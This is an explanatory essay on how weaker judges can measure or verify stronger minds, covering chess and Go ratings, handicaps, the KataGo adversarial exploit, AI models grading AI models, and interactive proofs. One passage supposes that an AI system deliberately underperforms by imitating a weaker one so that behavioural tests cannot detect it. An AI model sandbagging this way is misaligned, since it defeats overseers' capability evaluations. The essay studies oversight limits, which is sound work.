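Ten times as many games raise the lower bound by only about 400 points, and no number of wins gives an upper bound.

Players in between make it possible to estimate a gap even when the weaker player would never win a game. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats D, adding up the three leads gives an estimate for A against D. The estimate depends on enough games between neighbours. The best chess programs earned their ratings almost entirely against each other, so their ratings have no common zero with human ratings, and subtracting one from the other means little. The programs are rated around 3,600, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Taken at face value, the difference would imply that Carlsen at his best could score about one point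 in 60 games against them.

Draws narrow the rating gaps between the strongest players. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, and computer scientists proved in 2007 that this is true of draughts. Suppose a chess program draws 98 per cent of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the other 2 per cent. The perfect player would score 51 per cent on average and be rated seven points higher. A mind that understood chess completely could therefore be rated almost level with a program that understood it much less well but rarely made a losing mistake.

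Strong chess programs draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side, which then tries to win while the other tries to draw. Lewis asks whether these tournaments measure a further part of chess skill or a slightly different game, since the best programs would never have let such positions arise.

He also argues that never losing is different from being infinitely better. The top programs would not lose to a human in a million games, so on the ratio scale their strength relative to people has no limit. Yet few chess players would say the programs are infinitely better at chess, or even a million times better. Strong players usually lose only after a clear mistake. The programs do find moves that no human would, but the bigger difference is that they don't make such mistakes. Avoiding mistakes is an important part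 of chess, but perhaps it shouldn't count for nearly everything.

### Handicaps in Go

The margin of victory may not be a better guide than the bare result. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and whoever controls more of it at the end wins, so every game played to the end has a margin in points. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Professionals who analysed the first two games thought Lee had been doing well before they turned against him.

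During the match, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suggested that Lee might have been falling steadily behind through small errors that no human could see, while his territory still looked respectable. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would take a safe win by half a point over a risky win by twenty. For all anyone could tell, Yudkowsky wrote, AlphaGo might have won even if Lee had started with a one-stone handicap. After Lee won the fourth game, in which AlphaGo made some very strange moves, Yudkowsky added that this reading might be wrong and that the close games could have come from a quirk in the program's search method. In either case, spectators couldn't judge AlphaGo's lead from the score.

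Go players have long measured gaps in skill by giving the weaker player extra stones at the start and adjusting the number until each player wins about half the time. This works even when the stronger player would win every game without a handicap. Before strong programs existed, professionals also used handicaps to express how far they thought they were from perfection. They liked to speculate about how many stones they would need against a god who never made a mistake. Most guesses ranged from two to four, and some players wanted an extra stone if their lives were at stake.

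Games against programs have since partly tested these guesses. In the winter of 2016–17, a newer AlphaGo won all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals. By the reasoning above, that result implies a lead of at least about 500 rating points but sets no upper limit. In January 2018, Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave a two-stone handicap to Ke Jie, then widely regarded as the best human player, and won. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played two games with a two-stone handicap against the Korean program HanDol, although he gave back some of the advantage in points. He won the first after the program made an elementary mistake, and lost the second. Top professionals today seem to need two or three stones against the best programs.

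The professionals' guesses therefore look rather good, considering that no one had seen the standard of play they were guessing about. They had some unusual advantages. Stones gave them a unit for measuring differences in strength, they had given and received handicaps all their lives, and they had studied centuries of games in which slightly stronger players beat slightly weaker ones. But the test is incomplete, because the guesses were about a perfect player and the programs aren't perfect. So far, the handicap games have shown only that two stones was not too high. If programs keep improving and professionals eventually need five stones, the old guesses will have been too low.

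Handicap stones also don't add up reliably across different opponents. In May 2017 DeepMind's researchers reported that the latest AlphaGo could give three stones to the version that had beaten Lee, which would put people more than three stones behind if the gaps could simply be added. DeepMind cautioned that a lead measured between two of its programs would not carry over to human opponents, and the later handicap games suggest it was right.

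### Giving grandmasters a knight or a rook

Chess players give a handicap, called odds, by starting without one of their pieces. A knight is worth about three pawns and a rook about five, and between two grandmasters, starting without either would normally lose the game. Leela's developers trained a network to play from such positions, and the table shows its results. The time limits list each player's minutes for the whole game and the seconds added after every move.

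| Leela's missing piece | Opponents | Time limit | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Grandmaster Awonder Liang | 3 min + 2 s | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Knight | Liang, other games of the same match | First set at 10 min + 5 s | 0, 3, 1 | 38% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
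| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* describes the unusual terms of the next contest, in which Liang could ask for a different time limit after every two games. He won none of the ten games at the fastest limit, and other top grandmasters who tried it had similar results, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The figures for rook odds are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

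These results show that the lead is large. A player that can start without a rook in fast games against the world's best players, and still win three quarters of the points, is much further ahead than an even match could reveal. But the measured lead depends heavily on the conditions. With the same piece missing, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in slow ones. That gap is almost 600 points, compared with the 500 or so that Leela's developers give as the usual difference in quality between fast and slow chess.

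An earlier post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, explains that extra time helps the player with the extra piece more than it helps the other side. In very fast games, with one minute each and an extra second per move, Leela scored 178 wins, two draws and no losses against strong opponents. Anyone good enough to win a slow game with an extra knight should therefore have an even chance at some time limit in between. For that player, the gap could be stated in minutes instead of pieces. The two measures are hard to convert into one another, and neither has a better claim to be the true size of the gap.

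Giving odds also rewards skill at provoking mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that keeping the position tense matters much more in these games than finding the best moves. Leela may give up a couple more pawns, making a bad position objectively worse, to give its opponent more chances to go wrong. With a rook missing, it would lose every game to a perfect player. The size of the handicap Leela can give therefore depends on how often people make mistakes under pressure. A machine that understood chess perfectly but had learned nothing about human weaknesses might do worse.

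Preparation also affects results. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* is one player's account of winning with an opening about 250 years old. The win was fair, but it shows only that the player had found one good line of play.

Leela's developers have steadily raised the handicaps. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced public challenges in which Leela would start without either knight, or without its queen while its opponent gave up a knight. One challenge offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games. Chess programs had already been unbeatable in even games for many years, but the odds they could give still grew quickly, largely because developers had begun to train them for odds games. Anyone who judged the machine's full lead by the first successful knight-odds match would have been underestimating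 it within a year or so.

### A standard that nobody has to be clever to use

In some chess positions, judges can compare a player's moves directly with perfect play. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to calculate the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. Endgame tables store these results, along with moves that preserve a win or a draw. A person who barely knows the rules can look up a position and find out whether a grandmaster, or a program, has just thrown away a win.

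In the late 1970s, the American chess champion Walter Browne bet the computer scientist Ken Thompson that he could win with a king and queen against a king and rook, a standard ending that textbooks treated as fairly easy. The rules gave him 50 moves. Thompson's computer defended using an early complete table of the ending. Browne started from a position that perfect play would win in 31 moves, and failed. After studying the ending for a couple of weeks, he tried again and took the rook on the fiftieth move.

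In this chess ending, the gap can be measured in moves and has a firm upper bound, because no player can do better than the table. The gap was also larger than experts had supposed. Grandmasters thought they knew the ending, and no human defender had been good enough to show them otherwise. In some seven-piece positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves, most of which look aimless to people, so experts understand those positions even less.

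Tables can't cover the whole game, because no computer can store all the positions with 32 pieces. For those positions, people check a player's moves against a stronger program's, so the check is only as accurate as that program.

### When a weak opponent beats a strong program

Every method so far, except the tables, assumes that playing strength is a single quantity, so a player who beats a champion should also beat anyone the champion can beat. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found an exception. They trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any human. The adversary was a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily. It won by getting KataGo to form a large circle of stones and then capturing the whole circle, a danger that KataGo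 missed but an ordinary amateur would have seen. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

The rating formula gives absurd answers when the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's 97 per cent score against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 points. KataGo was many hundreds of points ahead of any amateur, so the adversary should have been more than a thousand points ahead of the people who were beating it.

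KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this type, which made the original attack much less effective. Researchers tested several defences, including training against a series of adversaries and using a different kind of network, but newly trained adversaries could still beat each of them, so the weakness was more than a single bug. Even so, a professional who simply tries to play good Go against these programs still loses. Yudkowsky had called the AlphaGo of 2016 "superhuman with bugs", and the description fits KataGo well. A long run of wins shows that a program is better than the opponents it played and others like them, but it is much weaker evidence of how the program would do against someone looking for a weakness to exploit.

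### How much of a machine's lead people can learn

A lead in results may consist partly of ideas that people could learn, as physicists learned Feynman's methods. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is a good test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many familiar human concepts inside its network. The match is probably incomplete. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human concepts could be detected in another strong chess network with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones.

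In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract knowledge from AlphaZero that people didn't have, and to teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers looked for simple patterns in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger along the continuation it selected than along those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a concept.

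They then discarded most of the concepts. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if the weaker version got better at new positions of the same kind. They also required that, before training, the weaker version chose a different move from the full AlphaZero in more than 80 per cent of the positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked whether each remaining concept could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that remained.

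The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before seeing the solutions and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. One improved from none out of 12 to five, while the one who had started best went only from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

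In one puzzle a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later, so the detour only seemed to waste time. The grandmaster knew each part of the plan but hadn't thought of combining them in this position.

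Schut and colleagues fairly call the study a proof of concept. Four grandmasters took part, each saw different concepts, and the later puzzles may have been easier. No grandmaster studied randomly chosen AlphaZero moves for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters look for unusual ideas as part of their work. The study also accepted only AlphaZero's move as the correct answer to each puzzle.

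The study shows that grandmasters can quickly learn at least some of what gives AlphaZero its lead. It can't show what share, because the researchers had selected concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn. In one layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and positions from human games in 7,857. That difference of about 5 per cent doesn't measure the share either, because a direction in a network isn't a fixed amount of chess knowledge, and a player could lose every game because of a few missing ideas. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the moves after the lesson, and one described an idea he had just been shown as "hard to spot".

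## What a weaker judge cannot see

In chess and Go the rules decide who has won, so even a beginner can tell which of two champions won a game. With most intellectual work, such as an essay, a diagnosis or a research plan, someone has to judge how good it is. Unless the answer is easy to check, a judge who misses the difference between two answers will give them the same mark.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on this observation. A judge's resolution is the set of differences it can perceive. Mahran describes it by sorting everything the judge might meet into groups whose members look the same to that judge. The judge's conclusions depend only on what it perceives, so it has to treat all the members of a group alike. One mind is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair that the other can. Often neither of two minds is sharper overall,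 because each sees differences that the other misses. For example, KataGo was far better at Go than any amateur, but amateurs saw a danger to its circle of stones that it failed to detect.

### Why a pass sets only a lower bound

Mahran gives the example of a judge who marks worked solutions. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either sound or flawed, so there are 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer and so can distinguish only ten kinds. In Mahran's echo test, the judge sends the examinee a solution, and the examinee must return one that looks the same to the judge.

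| What the examinee notices | Fewest possible mistakes on the 20 solutions |
|---|---|
| The reasoning and the answer | 0 |
| Only the answer | 0 |
| Only the answer, and it takes an 8 for a 3 | 2 |
| The reasoning and the answer, but it takes an 8 for a 3 | 2 |

The examinee that notices everything is sharper than the judge. It can easily ignore differences in the reasoning and pass by sending back any solution with the right final answer, so its replies don't distinguish it from the examinee that never looks at the reasoning. The examinees that mistake an 8 for a 3 can't avoid mistakes, because they can't respond to a difference they don't see. Each has to give the same reply to two solutions that look identical to it, and no reply ends in both a 3 and an 8.

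Mahran proves that this holds generally. As long as every question has an acceptable answer, an examinee at least as sharp as its judge can draw every distinction it needs to pass any test the judge can grade. No such test reveals more about the examinee's resolution than the echo test does. A pass therefore shows that the examinee is at least as sharp as the judge, but not how much sharper it is.

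Harder questions don't solve the problem, because they demand more of the examinee without changing what the judge can see in the replies. Only a judge that can make finer distinctions can raise the lower bound. The judge also gets no warning that its distinctions are too coarse, because seeing two things it can't tell apart is the same to it as seeing one thing twice.

A failure doesn't put a firm upper bound on the examinee's ability either, since an examinee smarter than the judge may misjudge what the judge will accept. If a system deliberately underperformed by imitating a weaker system perfectly, no test of its behaviour could distinguish the two. Anyone who argues from such tests that a system lacks a dangerous ability therefore has to assume that it was trying to do well.

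### What the theory leaves out

The lower bound is certain only if the judge tries every possible question. In the example, if the judge tried ten of the 20 solutions at random, an examinee that gets both of the 8s wrong and everything else right would have a 24 per cent chance of escaping notice. Real AI systems can receive too many different inputs for anyone to try them all, and Mahran does not estimate how many would be enough. An examinee can also pass by luck. If it confuses two questions and answers at random, it has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both. Five independent attempts at each question reduce this to less than one in a thousand.

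The theory is also mainly about behaviour. Researchers can look inside an AI system as well as read its replies, so they have evidence that an ordinary examiner doesn't. Mahran points out that their instruments also have limited resolution. If an instrument gives the same reading for two internal states, researchers can't conclude that the system treats those states alike.

The most serious limitation is that the theory counts the distinctions a mind can make but ignores what it takes to use those distinctions. As Mahran acknowledges, a machine that copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything. The same problem applies to judges. A beginner at chess can see that a pawn has moved one square without knowing that the move has lost the game. By the strict definition, the beginner's resolution on a chessboard is as fine as a grandmaster's, because both can tell the positions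 apart.

The theory is useful for understanding quality only if "perception" means the judge's assessment, such as whether a position is winning, level or losing. The argument still works, because a verdict can't depend on anything the assessment leaves out. But assessments can improve, so the beginner might see the lost game after an hour's thought or a year's study, and the theory gives no way to calculate how long it would take. It explains why there is a limit to how well a judge can assess someone more capable, but not where that limit is.

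### Knowing another mind from the inside

A judge who could read another mind's program might seem much better placed than one who sees only its answers. Samuel Alexander, whose work on the Archimedean property casts doubt on placing all minds on a number line, proved a theorem about how much such a judge could know. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* describes machines that do nothing but list the truths they know, forever. They never make mistakes, they draw every logical consequence of what they know, and they learn nothing new from outside.

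He ranks these agents with ordinals, numbers that continue the count past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1 and ω + 2. Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the endless series built this way stands for ω. In general, a program that prints only programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals they stand for. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program.

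Suppose agent A knows that agent B is always truthful, and also knows programs that list what B knows. Alexander proves that A's level must then be higher than B's:

1. A knows a program that lists every program B recognises as standing for an ordinal.
2. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything on the list really does stand for an ordinal.
3. A program that prints only such programs stands for an ordinal itself, so A knows that the listing program does too. The ordinal it stands for is B's level.
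4. A's level is above every ordinal for which A knows a program, so it is above B's level.

It follows that one of these ideal agents can't both have a complete account of what an equal or stronger agent knows and be able to vouch for all of it.

This limit applies only to complete knowledge, so a weaker agent could still know a great deal about a stronger one. The converse of the theorem is false: one agent can be above another without meeting the theorem's conditions, so a judge's failure to meet them doesn't show whether the judge or the machine is ahead. The theorem also doesn't measure the size of any gap. Real minds make mistakes, run out of time and learn from the world. A developer has a copy of an AI model's program but can't guarantee that everything the model asserts is true, so the theorem doesn't rank the two.

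It is also debatable whether the ordinals measure intelligence. Alexander acknowledges that an agent might learn of a very large ordinal from a trusted mathematics professor. That could raise the agent's level, but few people would say it had made the agent much smarter.

Alexander uses the theorem to question whether machines could go on designing ever smarter machines. A designer would presumably know the new machine's program and know that the machine is mathematically truthful, so the designer would rank above it in intelligence. This argument seems too quick, since people often build things they can't guarantee, and programmers have long lost to their own chess programs. Alexander concludes only that such an intelligence explosion is not inevitable. He also mentions that two designers could get around the argument by each writing part of the program and keeping it secret from the other.

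### Students marking other students

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested whether people who are bad at something can recognise when others do it better. They argued that people often need the same skills to judge a piece of work as to produce it. They gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later, they asked the top and bottom quarters, 36 students in all, to mark five other students' tests without an answer key. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's, and the markers knew this.

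| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Own average score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Correlation between marks given and true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Average error per test marked, in questions | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The weaker students could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent, since their marks bore some relation to the true scores. But marking their classmates' tests didn't help them judge their own. Beforehand, they estimated that their own test was better than about 61 per cent of the others, when it was really better than about 10 per cent. Afterwards they did not lower these estimates, and if anything they raised them slightly. The top students had assumed that most people found the test as easy as they did, and they raised their estimates of their own rank when they saw that this was wrong.

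A simple model shows why marking without a key is so hard for a weak marker. Suppose each question has five options, as in the grammar test, and the marker accepts an answer only if it matches the one she would have given. If she knows a fraction j of the answers, the examinee knows a fraction a, and they make their mistakes at random, the expected mark is

mark = ja + (1 − j)(1 − a)/4

The first term covers the questions that both get right. The second covers those on which both happen to choose the same wrong option.

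| Examinee's true score | Marker knows 90% | Marker knows 60% | Marker knows 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 55% | 40% | 25% |

All three markers would put the examinees in the right order on a long enough test, but the weaker the marker, the smaller the gaps appear. For the weakest marker, the difference between 100 and 60 per cent shrinks to five percentage points. That is one question on a test of 20, so a little bad luck could hide it. Real markers can do better, because people sometimes recognise an answer as better than their own.

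Training helped students to see their own mistakes. In another of Kruger and Dunning's studies, 140 students tried ten logic problems. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 of them on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems. Those from the bottom quarter who had the lesson lowered their estimates to 1.0 and correctly judged whether they had got a problem right or wrong in 9.3 cases out of ten, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't have it. Such training isn't available to someone judging a machine whose methods nobody can teach.

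### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

Many researchers now doubt the usual explanation for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that low performers greatly overestimate themselves. If most people think they are above average and their guesses are only loosely related to their scores, low scorers will overestimate themselves a lot and high scorers will underestimate themselves a little, however much insight either group has. The grammar study shows how strong this objection is. On average, the students guessed that they had done better than 68 per cent of their classmates. If every student had made exactly that guess, the bottom quarter would have overestimated its rank by 58 percentile points, compared with the actual 51, and the top quarter would have underestimated its rank by 21, compared with the actual 19.

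Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two tests that avoid this problem and applied them to 929 people. In one, they checked whether people's guesses about their own intelligence are more scattered among the less intelligent, and found no significant sign that they were. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, disputes their conclusion, partly because of how they converted people's rankings of themselves into IQ scores. A ranking gives an order but not the distances between ranks. Gignac and Zajenkowski spaced the scores evenly, and Hiller argues that a bell curve would probably have been more suitable.

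Newer studies also disagree. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026) reports that among 383 students who took an English test, low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who know little about politics generally admit it. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) rejects Kruger and Dunning's explanation based on a reasoning test, but its data still show that poor performers used less information when they judged their own answers.

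Most of this dispute is about why people misjudge themselves. The marking study is more relevant to judging a smarter machine, and the standard criticism doesn't explain its result, because overrating yourself doesn't make you worse at marking a stranger's grammar test. But the study is fairly weak evidence. The sample was small, and the tests covered the whole range of scores, so the study doesn't show how well either group could judge work better than its own.

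### Judging people who are smarter

In *The good judge of intelligence*, published in the journal *Intelligence*, Christoph Heine and colleagues studied how well people judge the intelligence of others. According to *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026), 198 people in Germany watched 50 one-minute videos of people whose intelligence the researchers had already tested. The people in the videos did short tasks, such as reading out a weather report or explaining the word "symmetry". After each video, the viewers rated the person's intelligence on a five-point scale.

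Viewers who were more intelligent, better at reading emotions or more satisfied with their lives were more accurate, but these links were weak, with no correlation above 0.23. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum page about the study, puts the correlation between viewers' intelligence and their accuracy at about 0.21, so differences in intelligence accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy. *Nonlinear Relationship Between Rating Accuracy and IQ*, a thesis on how well job interviewers rate candidates, calls intelligence the strongest predictor of accuracy that studies have consistently found.

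The good judges in Heine's study relied on how clearly people spoke, what they said, and the words they used. These are sensible clues to differences between people but poor ones for judging a language model, because even a fairly weak model can write fluently with a large vocabulary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes trying to rank people above himself in *The Level Above Mine*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He lent a friend a book on probability by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and the friend said Jaynes was like a "thousand-year-old vampire", a creature that in fantasy stories grows more powerful with age. Yudkowsky knew exactly what he meant. When Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, the friend awkwardly said no. Another friend, asked to name someone with much more natural intelligence than Yudkowsky, chose the mathematician John Conway, whom the friend had worked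 with on a problem at a summer camp.

Yudkowsky was unsure what this second comparison meant. Conway might have been showing his skill in a subject he had mastered, while Yudkowsky had never had the same chance. Conway's mind might have been better suited to mathematics and worse suited to AI research. Or Conway might have been smarter in every way. Yudkowsky also notes that authors can show only their best side in a book, which would make Jaynes look more formidable than he was in conversation.

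Yudkowsky proposes a general rule that people can't distinguish between levels too far above their own. He recalls someone earnestly telling him that he was really bright and "ought to go to college". He suggests that perhaps everyone more than about one standard deviation above you, or 15 IQ points, starts to look the same, but he calls the figure a wild guess and offers no data for it. His own story may count against a strict version of the rule. If he and Jaynes were both well above the first friend, the friend could still tell them apart. Heine's videos could in principle test the idea, if researchers checked whether viewers' ratings became less accurate for people much more intelligent than the viewers.

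### Combining judges who see different things

A group of judges can have a finer resolution than any of its members. If a second judge in Mahran's example reads only the reasoning and the two compare notes, they can tell all 20 solutions apart. The examinee that notices everything can still pass on every solution, but the one that reads only answers now makes at least ten mistakes. Comparing notes raises the lower bound without improving either judge's own resolution.

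A group of judges, however large, cannot see a difference that none of its members perceives, so adding judges helps only if they notice different things. Four judges who each see a single yes-or-no feature of a digit could together identify all ten digits, if the four features were the right ones. Ten judges who all see the same feature can only sort the digits into two groups. Mahran proves that an extra judge improves the group's resolution only by telling apart some pair that no existing member can.

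If one judge in a group of ten sees a flaw in an argument, the other nine still have to decide whether the flaw is real. Kruger and Dunning's marking study suggests that the weaker judges may be bad at this.

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other AI models, so it matters whether those models see different things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges had no answer key, but the researchers did. They measured how similar two models were by how often they gave the same answer, after allowing for how often each was right:

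similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each get 80 per cent of five-option questions right would agree about 65 per cent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree 79 per cent of the time instead, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a good judge. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case the preference reversed the order of two models. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67 per cent of the time. When the same questions were multiple-choice, Llama had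 scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 41 per cent.

The marker who accepts only answers that match her own would make the same error in an extreme form. If she knew only 60 per cent of the answers, she would give a perfect examinee 60 per cent and an exact copy of herself full marks. A judge like this can mistake a much smarter mind for a worse one, because every correct answer the judge doesn't know looks like a mistake.

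Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that is still true of today's much stronger models, a panel of the best ones may detect little that one of them alone would miss. In their experiments, a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers improved more when the two were less alike. So a person who is weaker than every machine on a panel might still be worth including if she notices something the machines all miss.

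## Checking answers one could not have found

Judges who rely only on their own opinion may mistake a better answer for a worse one, but some answers are much easier to check than to find, so even a far weaker judge can be certain that they are right. The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole demonstrated this at a meeting in New York in 1903. On one blackboard he worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. On another he multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. According to E. T. Bell, Cole didn't say a word and the audience applauded. Cole later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

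The difference in work between finding factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot, Paul Zimmermann and colleagues split a 250-digit number into two factors of 125 digits each, using the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. Someone checking the answer by long multiplication would have to multiply 15,625 pairs of digits. At ten seconds a pair, that would take about 43 hours, plus time for the addition. A computer can check the answer in a tiny fraction of a second.

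Cole's audience learned that his factors were right, but the multiplication didn't show whether he had found them by brilliance, luck or patience.

### Certificates and the class NP

The two factors are a certificate, extra information that makes a correct answer easy to check, even for someone who could not have found it. Computer scientists use certificates to define NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube.

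Suppose a delivery firm asks a machine whether any route visits all its customers in less than 1,000 kilometres. If the machine finds one, anyone can check it by following it on a map and adding up the distances. If the machine finds none, a judge may not be able to tell whether such a route exists, because nobody knows of a kind of short proof that would always work when there isn't one.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without help. Whether P and NP are the same is a major open problem in computer science. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) puts it informally as whether everything "efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable". If P and NP are the same, a judge who can quickly check an answer could in principle find it too. Most experts think they differ. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my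 kitchen*, put his confidence in this at 96 per cent.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A judge who can ask questions may be able to check more than certificates allow. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look the same to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly. If they don't, he has to guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the judge can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she still can't see the difference.

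In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a verifier with little time questions a prover who may have unlimited ability and may lie. The verifier can choose its questions at random. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such a verifier can check the answer to any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. These include which side can force a win in many board games, as long as the number of moves doesn't grow too fast with the size of the board. Computer scientists already knew that interactive proofs can't go beyond this class, so the result is written IP = PSPACE.

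The proof builds on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found shortly before, which lets a verifier check a sum far too long to add up. For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula 2x + 3y + xy has four possible values, 0, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11.

1. The prover claims that the total is 11.
2. He adds up the formula over y only, leaving x open, and sends the result, 5x + 3. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
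3. She picks a random number for x, say 7. At 7 his formula gives 38, so he must now defend 38. He puts x = 7 into the original formula and sends the result, 10y + 14. She checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 14 and 24, add up to 38.
4. She picks a random number for y, say 4, where his new formula gives 54. She then works out the original formula for x = 7 and y = 4 herself, and gets 14 + 12 + 28 = 54. She accepts the claim.

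Now suppose he claims that the total is 12. He can't send 5x + 3, because its two values add up to 11, so he might send 6x + 3, whose values are 3 and 9. That passes the first check. But at x = 7 it gives 45, where the true value is 38, so he has another false number to defend. The same thing happens at each step until the verifier does the last calculation herself and catches him, unless she happens to pick a number where his false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so if she chooses among a million numbers, he has at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping at each step.

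The verifier saves no work with two variables, but with 100 variables the sum has about 10³⁰ terms and she needs only about 100 rounds. Shamir showed how to turn questions such as "Can White force a win?" into arithmetic of this kind.

The guarantee against lies doesn't weaken as the prover gets smarter, which makes it especially useful to a weaker judge. It holds only if the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices, the verifier does her own short calculations correctly, and someone has put the question into an exact mathematical form. Nobody has such a form for questions like whether a treaty will keep the peace. The theorem also assumes that the prover can find the right answers, which a real machine may not be able to do. Even an honest superintelligence would fail the test if it could neither add up the 10³⁰ terms nor find a shortcut.

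### Proofs that a program can check

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, but people make mistakes when they check long ones. A proof checker such as Lean removes most of this risk. Someone writes the theorem, the definitions and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or require an understanding of why it works. AI systems have become good at translating proofs into this form, a change that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) covers.

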